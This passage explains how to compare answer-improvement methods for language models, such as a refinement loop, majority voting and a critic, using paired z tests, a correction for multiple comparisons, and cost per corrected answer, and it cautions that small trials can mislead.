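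Beating the draft at z = 2.6 doesn't show that the loop is the best use of the budget. Suppose a vote of four, at about the same cost, gets 740 of the 1,000 questions right, compared with 725 for the loop. If only the loop is right on 40 questions and only the vote is right on 55, then z is about −1.5. The test doesn't show which method is more accurate, but the vote is the better choice for an interactive assistant because its calls can run in parallel. When the methods differ in price, the cost per net corrected answer can be used to choose between them.

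Testing several alternatives makes it more likely that one will win by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With four comparisons, the required z rises from 1.96 to about 2.5, which the result of 60 against 35 only just passes. Baxevanakis and Yang didn't test their critic's loss of 37 against 59 for significance, but the formula gives a z of about −2.2. That would count as evidence of harm if it were the only planned comparison, but not if it were one of four.

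Their study also shows that a small trial can mislead. Increasing the vote from eight samples to 16 appeared to add 2 points on 200 questions, but it added only 0.15 points, or seven questions, on the full set of 4,651.
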